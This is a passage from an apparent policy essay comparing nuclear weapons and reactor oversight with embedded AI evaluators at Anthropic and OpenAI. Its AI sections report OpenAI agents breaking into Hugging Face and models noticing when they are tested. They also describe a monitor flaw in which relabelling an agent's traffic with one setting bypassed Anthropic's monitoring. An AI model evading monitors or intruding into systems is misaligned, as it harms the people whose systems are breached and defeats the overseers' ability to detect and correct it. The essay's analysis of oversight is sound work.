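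Secrecy is part of the reason. Garamendi writes that staff in House members' personal offices mostly cannot hold the clearances that nuclear briefings often require, so a member may have to attend without an adviser who works only for them. The House Armed Services Committee also gets most of its intelligence briefings from the Pentagon's own intelligence agency and hears less from other agencies that might disagree.

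Lack of interest also limits congressional oversight, since nuclear policy wins few votes. A former chair of the House subcommittee on strategic forces said she was used to debating it with the same handful of members. Alarm oversight cannot make up for this, because the public never sees a target list and so cannot complain about it. If legislators do not look for problems themselves, they will probably never learn of them.

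### Who can order a launch?

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. No statute explicitly grants this sole authority. The executive branch derives it from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief, and Congress has never set rules for its use.

The risk became clear after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Two days later Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to ask what would prevent an unstable president from ordering a nuclear strike. She had no formal way to intervene, so she had to seek informal assurances. Milley was the president's senior military adviser, but he was outside the chain of command and had no authority to stop a launch either. Just Security's *2022 Update* (2022) describes the arrangement as "nearly unchecked presidential power" and calls for a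 law to limit it.

In 2017 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would have required Congress to declare war before a president could launch a first nuclear strike (ICAS, *Take Away Trump's Power to Nuke First*, 2017). The bill made no progress. One supporter, in remarks published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, said it would need many more sponsors and a Republican leadership much more nervous about the president. Singh (2018), in *The United States Congress and nuclear war powers*, calls Congress's record on nuclear war powers "legislative nonfeasance", a failure to do its duty.

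Such a law faces serious objections. One is that a vote could take too long. Missiles can cross between continents in about half an hour, so nobody proposes waiting for a vote before retaliating. This objection is much weaker for a first strike, where the president chooses the moment and could consult others. Some people also fear that a limit on first use would weaken deterrence or worry allies who rely on American protection. And a president might argue that the law was unconstitutional because Congress has no power to direct military campaigns.

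A more modest proposal would require a second official, such as the defence secretary, to agree to a first strike. That would be quicker than a vote and would guard against a sudden impulse. But the president appoints the defence secretary and can dismiss one who refuses, so this check would have the same weakness as a board whose members the chief executive can replace. A second official whom the president could not remove would be a better check, but would raise the constitutional objection again.

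### Does Congress defer too much?

Garamendi argues that Congress has become "overly deferential" to the nuclear establishment. His main example is Sentinel, a new land-based missile. The Pentagon's estimate of its cost rose from $77.7 billion in 2020 to $140.9 billion by July 2024. The overrun was so large that the law required the Pentagon to cancel the programme or certify that it was essential, and the Pentagon certified it. In May 2025 the air force disclosed that it could not reuse the old silos as planned and would have to dig new ones.

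Garamendi says Congress held no hearings on these delays and overruns. He repeatedly proposed limits on Sentinel's funding, but the House Armed Services Committee voted them down, most recently by 42 votes to 15. Since 2017, Congress has required the air force to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert. The companies building Sentinel spent $226 million on lobbying over four election cycles, and nobody with comparable money lobbies for fewer missiles.

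Another example is the production of plutonium pits, the cores that set off modern warheads. In 2014 Congress ordered the government's nuclear weapons agency to be able to make 80 a year by 2027. The agency reported in 2017 that it could not do so before 2033. Congress then moved the deadline to 2030, still three years earlier than the agency had said was possible.

Garamendi has opposed Sentinel for years, and some of the colleagues who outvoted him may have examined the same evidence and disagreed. His examples also don't quite fit the word "deferential". Congress ignored its own experts when it set the deadline for pits. It also kept paying for a nuclear cruise missile that President Biden wanted to cancel, although several senior officers supported the weapon. So Congress is willing to overrule the executive branch, but in these cases it did so to get more weapons or faster production.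 The pattern is similar to McMahon's in 1949, even though the joint committee has been gone for almost fifty years.

### When Congress did say no

Congress has limited the programme several times. The 1946 act put the weapons under civilian control, after a fight over an earlier bill that would have given the military much more power. In 1948 Truman refused a military request for custody of them. But by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

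The joint committee deserves credit for one important safeguard. In 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons loaded on allied aircraft, with little to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. Their warnings helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for weapons in Europe in 1962. This was patrol oversight at its best, because the members went to look, knew enough to recognise the danger, and reported it to people who could fix it. Members could also support this safeguard without wanting fewer weapons.

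After the Vietnam War, Congress became more willing to challenge weapons programmes. In 1985 it limited the number of MX missiles to 50, half what President Reagan wanted. In 1992 it halted nuclear tests for nine months and restricted later tests, against the wishes of the first President Bush. President Clinton then extended the halt.

Congress's most dependable tool has been its control of the budget. In 1949 appropriators barred the commission from starting construction until it had accurate cost estimates. Officials said this would delay one plant by at least five months. In the 2000s David Hobson, a Republican who chaired a House appropriations subcommittee, refused to fund a factory for up to 450 plutonium pits a year, because nobody had tied that figure to the size of the stockpile. Three of the four committees involved supported the factory, but without his agreement the government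 did not build it.

The Senate also has a veto over treaties, and its decisions on them have sometimes restrained the nuclear programme and sometimes protected it from restraint. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In 2010 it approved the New START treaty with Russia, which capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, but supporters had to accept a programme to modernise the arsenal in return. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, according to the Office of Congressman John Garamendi's *Garamendi Pens Article on Nuclear Weapons Oversight in Harvard Law School Journal* (2026).

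The budget cases suggest that legislators are more likely to restrain the weapons programme when overseeing it is not their main job. Appropriators have to weigh a warhead factory against dams and research, so they have a reason to ask whether the country needs it. The joint committee had no such reason, and in its early years it generally defended the commission against the House Appropriations Committee. It once kept the Senate in session until dawn to win a budget compromise that the commission could accept.

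Dividing responsibility does not guarantee restraint either. Several committees have shared oversight of nuclear weapons since 1977, and Garamendi complains that some questions now belong to none of them. Hobson could block the factory because he controlled its money, understood the case for it well enough to find the gap in it, and did not mind disappointing its supporters. Congress can pass laws that give a committee control of the money and access to information, but it has no reliable way to make the committee's members willing to disappoint a project's supporters.

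## Did safety inspectors hold their ground in the nuclear complex?

Congress could refuse to fund a weapons factory, but it could not check day to day whether the existing ones were safe. That was the inspectors' job, and for more than forty years most inspectors at American nuclear weapons plants worked for the agency that needed the weapons.

### One agency with conflicting duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from those reactors, while it continued to make weapons. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, Walker (2000) writes that these duties were in many respects incompatible, and that the commission lost public trust by putting weapons and promotion first. The commissioners knew that one bad accident could ruin the young industry, but they also feared that strict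 rules would scare investors away.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway, under rules that let a company start building and settle the remaining safety questions before applying to operate. After the commission clashed with the Joint Committee, Congress required the panel's reports on such applications to be public from 1957. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

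When Congress split up the commission in 1974, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited the power to license private companies. The old commission had never needed a licence for its own weapons plants, so they stayed outside the NRC's reach and passed to what became the Department of Energy. One reason to keep them there was secrecy, since the NRC held public hearings and published most of its files. Another was that an outside regulator might have closed the country's only source of some weapon part. The energy secretary therefore became what the law calls the "operator and regulator" of the same plants (quoted in Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

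### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, about 16 miles from Denver, made plutonium pits from 1952. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. After the 1969 fire, independent scientists tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. Much of it had come from drums of contaminated oil that had leaked in an open field for years. The neighbours had not known about the drums, although the plant's managers and the Atomic Energy Commission had.

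The government long held that ordinary waste laws did not apply to weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court in Tennessee ruled, in a case about a plant other than Rocky Flats, that the hazardous waste law did apply. This gave agencies with no stake in weapons production a reason to investigate the plants. In 1987 Jim Stone, an engineer whom Rocky Flats had laid off, took allegations about the plant to the FBI. Investigators also obtained an internal 1986 memo in which Energy Department staff admitted that some of the plant's waste facilities were illegal.

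On 6 June 1989 more than 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the government-owned plant. They got in by falsely telling its managers they had come to discuss a possible terrorist threat.

Pit production stopped later that year and never resumed at Rocky Flats. Rockwell, the contractor that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million, a record for a hazardous waste case but less than the bonuses it had earned at the plant. Under Becker's condition for deterrence, a fine smaller than the gain would not have deterred Rockwell even if it had been certain of getting caught. Members of the grand jury also wanted to charge individual managers and officials, but prosecutors refused, saying the evidence was too weak. Prosecutors never proved the most dramatic allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste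 at night.

The clean-up took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. In 2016 the plant's former operators settled a lawsuit by its neighbours for $375 million. Taxpayers paid the settlement because the government had promised to cover its contractors' liabilities.

The raid succeeded where self-regulation had failed, because the FBI did not need the plant's plutonium pits and could get a search warrant. But it came two decades after outsiders had found plutonium in the soil. It is also unclear whether the government would have let the plant stay shut if the Cold War had not been ending.

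### A board that could advise but not order

Congress had already created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 to oversee the weapons plants, as concern about them grew. The board is meant to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president appoints with the Senate's approval. It has about 130 employees, according to *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch.

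On paper, the Safety Board has a very strong right to information. The energy secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board itself considers necessary. But it cannot fine anyone or stop work. Its main tool is the formal recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. Accepting one commits the department to a plan with deadlines, and Congress and the press can question a rejection.

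For about thirty years this seemed to work. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an overview that predates the first clear refusal, records that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. That record may overstate the Safety Board's influence, because an adviser that cannot give orders has a reason to ask only for what it expects to get. The department also did not always act promptly on the recommendations it accepted. In 1994 the Safety Board asked it to make safe the plutonium and other dangerous material left over when production stopped. The department agreed but missed so many deadlines that the Safety Board issued a second recommendation on the subject in 2000.

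The department's first clear refusal concerned tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In a 2019 recommendation, the Safety Board warned that an accident such as a fire after an earthquake could expose nearby workers to dangerous doses. The department rejected the recommendation. The Safety Board then asked for a yearly report on safety improvements at the site, and in 2026 the department did not send one.

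### How the department narrowed access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which let the department decide what the Safety Board needed to see. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020 by limiting the energy secretary's power to refuse the board access. Congress's audit office later found that the order was wrong to give the department this decision. The Safety Board eventually prevailed. The department revised the order, and in February 2022, almost four years after the order was issued, the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together.

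The settlement held for a few years. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told Congress that it had no refusals to report for the previous six months (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). In January 2026 the Board still reported no formal refusals but complained of slow replies (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). On 10 March 2026 two senior officials sent the department's field offices a memorandum telling them to hold back anything they believed might fall outside the Board's authority and to refer the request to headquarters. By July the Board was reporting eight explicit refusals and calling its access problems the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

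Some of the refusals ended arrangements that had lasted for years. Safety Board staff could no longer listen to a regular call on which the weapons sites discussed safety problems. Reports from the Nevada site, where the government runs underground experiments with nuclear material, arrived with passages blacked out. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads, the Board wanted to review the electrical testers used on the weapons, because a stray current in a nuclear explosive can be very dangerous. Officials paused their cooperation while they considered whether the review was within the Board's remit, and it did not take place.

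The department's position has some basis. The officials who signed the memorandum argued that the Safety Board is an adviser, that some buildings at these sites are neither military nor nuclear, and that the law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions. They also wanted to protect the confidential discussions of the president and the secretary. But in its April 2026 reply, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out that the next sentence of the law entitles it to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. Congress also amended the law in 2020 to forbid the Board from publishing the department's internal deliberations, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to see them.

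Early access matters because the department is rewriting many of its safety rules. The memorandum limits the Safety Board to rules already in force, so the Board would see a weaker rule only after the department had adopted it.

The law sets no penalty for refusing the Safety Board access. The Board's remedy is to report refusals to Congress twice a year, which may then act, as it did after 2018. Neugeboren (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site.

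### An empty table

The Safety Board was also running out of members, and it needs three for a quorum. DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the Board had not been fully staffed since before the pandemic and lost its quorum in January 2025, when Joyce Connery, its former chair, retired. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that a second departure that October left only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027. She was still the only member in August 2026.

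The Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the defence act for 2020 stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. The same act restored the Safety Board's access but accidentally removed its best protection against vacancies. A president can now disable the board by not nominating replacements, without dismissing anyone.

After a year without a quorum, the Safety Board could offer the Energy Department only informal advice, The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025. The secretary could reject a formal recommendation but had to do so publicly, whereas informal advice requires no response. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not responding to requests. The Safety Board replies that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has, and that it had already delegated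 many of its functions to its chair and staff.

The federal safety board can still publish what it finds. In the summer of 2026 it warned Congress about a June fire at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reports that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, and that most of the plant's glove boxes lacked the required automatic fire suppression. The inspectors had no power to make anyone install the equipment, however accurately and often they described the problem.

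### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

Civilian reactors have a stronger system. The Atomic Energy Commission began stationing inspectors at some plants as a trial in 1974. The NRC adopted the practice, sent out 20 resident inspectors in 1978 and had them at every operating site by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the expansion.

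Each plant has at least two safety inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed the problems it recorded. Employees can also bring safety concerns to them directly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expected that inspectors who spend years at a plant might start to see things the plant's way. In an early paper, it called having at least two resident inspectors at a site the best protection against this. The NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program* lists other safeguards. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose any earlier relationships with its staff, and should avoid social events that plant employees attend.

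Resident inspectors report problems to the utility and to their own managers. The NRC can then order a shutdown, because no company may run a reactor without an NRC licence. The agency used this power in March 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. Utilities know this can happen, so an inspector's question carries more weight than the same question from the Safety Board.

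In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved changes that, together with others, cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Adopts Leaner, More Risk-Focused Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). By 2028, plants will also take over security drills from the NRC, which will observe them (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

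The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut on the grounds that plants have performed better since 2000 and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. Reducing inspections on those grounds is reasonable when time is limited. But the NRC is also changing how it grades problems and will record fewer minor ones, so a fall in recorded problems after 2026 will be poor evidence that the plants have become safer. In a letter to the NRC's chairman that September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the agency had properly assessed the combined effect of all its changes on safety and independent oversight.

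### Davis-Besse

Even a regulator that can close a plant may hesitate to do so. In 2001 inspectors found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February.

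When workers finally examined the lid in March, they found a hole about the size of a football. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, was keeping the cooling water in.

Rust and boric acid had been clogging filters inside the building for years, and the plant's staff had to change some of them far more often than usual. The resident inspectors knew about some of these symptoms but did not connect them with corrosion of the lid. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected and cleaned the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

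The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early. The inspector general believed the NRC had come to demand nearly absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law allowed it to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed the finding and said the staff had made a sound technical judgement. The staff had weighed the risk of cracked tubes, but nobody at the agency knew about the hole. Finding it required shutting the plant down and inspecting it, so the NRC could not have obtained proof of that danger while the reactor was running.

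### How far the comparison with AI holds

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that embedded AI evaluators deliberately imitate resident inspectors. But nuclear inspectors have the advantage that plutonium is scarce, can be weighed, and takes large plants and a long time to produce. Even so, in 1990 officials disclosed that about 28 kilograms of it, enough for several bombs, had collected in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats.

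A trained AI model is a set of files, and copying them removes nothing from the original. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but they could not learn from either figure what the company had trained or how it was using the result. They would have to read internal records and test the models themselves, so they would depend much more on the company's cooperation.

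Acid corroded the reactor at Davis-Besse for years, so inspectors had many chances to notice it. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 happened within about three months. A dispute over access as long as the one that began in 2018 would outlast several generations of AI models.

Reactor inspectors can also check a plant against detailed limits that engineers have refined over decades. AI is closer to nuclear power in 1956, when, as Walker records, the chairman of the reactor panel told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Without agreed limits, a developer can answer almost any warning by asking for more proof. The lesson of Davis-Besse is therefore more important for AI than for reactors. Uncertainty counts in favour of stopping if the rules make the developer show that it is safe to continue, but in favour of going on if inspectors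 have to show that it is dangerous.

Private ownership removes one obstacle to overseeing AI. The government owned the weapons plants, and its officials used that position to keep inspectors out, citing secrecy and the confidentiality of presidential advice. A private company has trade secrets but can't claim that privilege. But the civilian regulator, the NRC, could close private reactors because each one needed a licence. No federal law requires an AI developer to hold a licence to train or run a model, so no agency could suspend one if an inspector found something alarming. AI oversight today resembles the Safety Board's more than the NRC's, with weaker rights of access than the Board's.

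The wording of access rights matters for any technology. The Safety Board could contest each refusal because the law lets the Board, rather than the department, judge what the Board needs to see. An AI evaluator whose access depends on a contract may not be able to make that argument. Vacancies are as easy to guard against in AI as in nuclear safety, for example by letting members serve until their successors arrive.

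The timing may be the most worrying part of the nuclear record for a leading AI project. The Energy Department cooperated with the Safety Board for most of the three decades after the Cold War, when it was making few new weapons. The department issued the 2018 order in the same month that officials proposed two sites for making new plutonium pits, and the 2026 refusals came as production was rising quickly. Both episodes happened under President Trump, so his administrations' general dislike of regulation may explain them just as well as the production targets do. Either way, the inspectors lost access when the plants were getting busier and the department was loosening its safety rules.

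## What can evaluators inside an AI company see and publish?

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside an AI company, with access close to an employee's. This is the nearest thing AI has to a resident inspector. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The evaluators can see a great deal, but the companies still control much of what outsiders can read, and the evaluators cannot make the companies act on a bad finding.

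### Why testing moved inside

Outside testers have mostly examined models shortly before release, with much the same access that customers have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this can be too late, because a model can cause serious harm while its developer is still using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Such tests also miss much of the risk because it depends on the company around the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every copy in use. Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them.

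*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, adds that a finished model may show no sign of behaviour that was visible halfway through its training. It cites OpenAI's o3 model. During a long course of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success at tasks, the rate at which o3 mentioned that it might be taking a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who saw only the final version would not know when this began or what had encouraged it.

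METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, first tried working from the inside in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking parts of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed them entirely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

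The next attempt followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The evaluators were competent, but there were too few of them for an incident of that size.

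In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and said that Anthropic would do so regardless (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trained them. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, since some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

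### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require them to remove certain narrow kinds of sensitive information. METR can then tell readers that something was removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

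Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The evaluators are supposed to read this material on everyone else's behalf and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Where the evidence stays secret, the public has to rely on the evaluators' judgement, so it matters who picks and pays them.

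### How fast is Anthropic speeding up?

METR published its most detailed results on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

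The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was "around twice" as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

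In one check, which included models from all developers, METR's estimate fell noticeably, to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either is possible, and how alarming the result is depends heavily on which is correct.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. By simple arithmetic, Anthropic would be moving at only about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

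Outsiders could not see some of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that somebody looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Reporting progress that outsiders can't see may be the most useful thing embedded evaluators can do at a leading project, because its lead might exist only in systems it never sells. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

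### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. That finding is arguably more important than the doubling, but readers can't check it.

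METR used its right to comment and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled the matter, but other experts could have tried to interpret the evidence themselves.

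Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a broader power than under the terms it had announced three weeks earlier. The most likely reason is that METR had started work in August, before Amodei's pledge. But the narrower terms might not have kept much more of the evidence in the report, because Anthropic counts information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and a study of how fast a company's research is going consists largely of such information.

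The subject of an assessment may matter more than the wording of the agreement. Flaws in a company's safeguards are embarrassing, but they are less useful to a competitor than a method for doing research twice as fast. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text says so.

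METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the November cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, because if faster AI research is dangerous, nobody should publish instructions for it. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial lead would give the same explanation, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted.

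A legislature could in principle see the evidence in confidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's office for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

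Anthropic's caution is understandable, because parliamentary committees publish much of what they receive and a leak could not be undone. But White's letter did not even offer a private briefing. The American committee that oversaw nuclear weapons handled far more dangerous secrets for three decades. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting any report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

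### Two versions of one risk report

Embedded access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company published a report on the risks of its models, and it later shared a private version with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

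METR used the private figures to make its own estimate from one leading indicator, a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as below two. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but the company was less sure of this than anyone who read "not yet" would have assumed.

The difference affected a judgement about safety. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the old rate, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously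 have made in about seven months.

In May, METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's earlier report on the same risk, written in February. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so an evaluator's criticism can at least change what a developer publishes.

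### A low risk, but a weak case

METR's harshest review did not require embedding evaluators at Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. They examined whether Anthropic's models might pursue aims the company had not intended, with catastrophic results.

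Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July. They based that guess mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

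A model's lack of capability is a poor long-term reason to think the risk is low, because each new model is more capable. If Anthropic had relied on strong safeguards instead, the same conclusion might have held for the next generation of models. As it is, somebody has to repeat the assessment every few months, and the result may change quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the review before the October announcement, so Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the text. It did neither, for which it deserves credit, and the evaluators made only minor changes after its comments. But the decision was still the company's, and managers under more pressure from a share price or a rival's launch might decide differently.

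### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Each assessor's access depends on what it and OpenAI agree the evaluation needs.

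A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has already happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides have agreed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

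Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. One argument for the rule is that OpenAI's directors got into trouble in 2023 partly because they had not checked what two executives told them. But interviews are most valuable when an employee reveals something that management would prefer to keep quiet, and in those cases the rule gives management a say over whether it is published.

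Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but objects that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise, but hopes the pilot will be a step towards it.

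| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | The company's rights over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto publication or remove any part |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Remove anything that is not already public |
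| METR's team at Anthropic, under the terms announced in October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team can see | No veto; remove certain narrow kinds of information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for four months | Ask for cuts to confidential information; decide whether to confirm what staff have said |

The agreements are hard to rank. Anthropic's October terms let METR see the most and give it the firmest right to publish. But OpenAI is letting Apollo and METR study how it trains its models in some depth, and its ban on cutting unfavourable findings is valuable. The main weakness of OpenAI's version is that it leaves little room for unexpected findings, since an evaluator confined to one training run will not find a problem in another.

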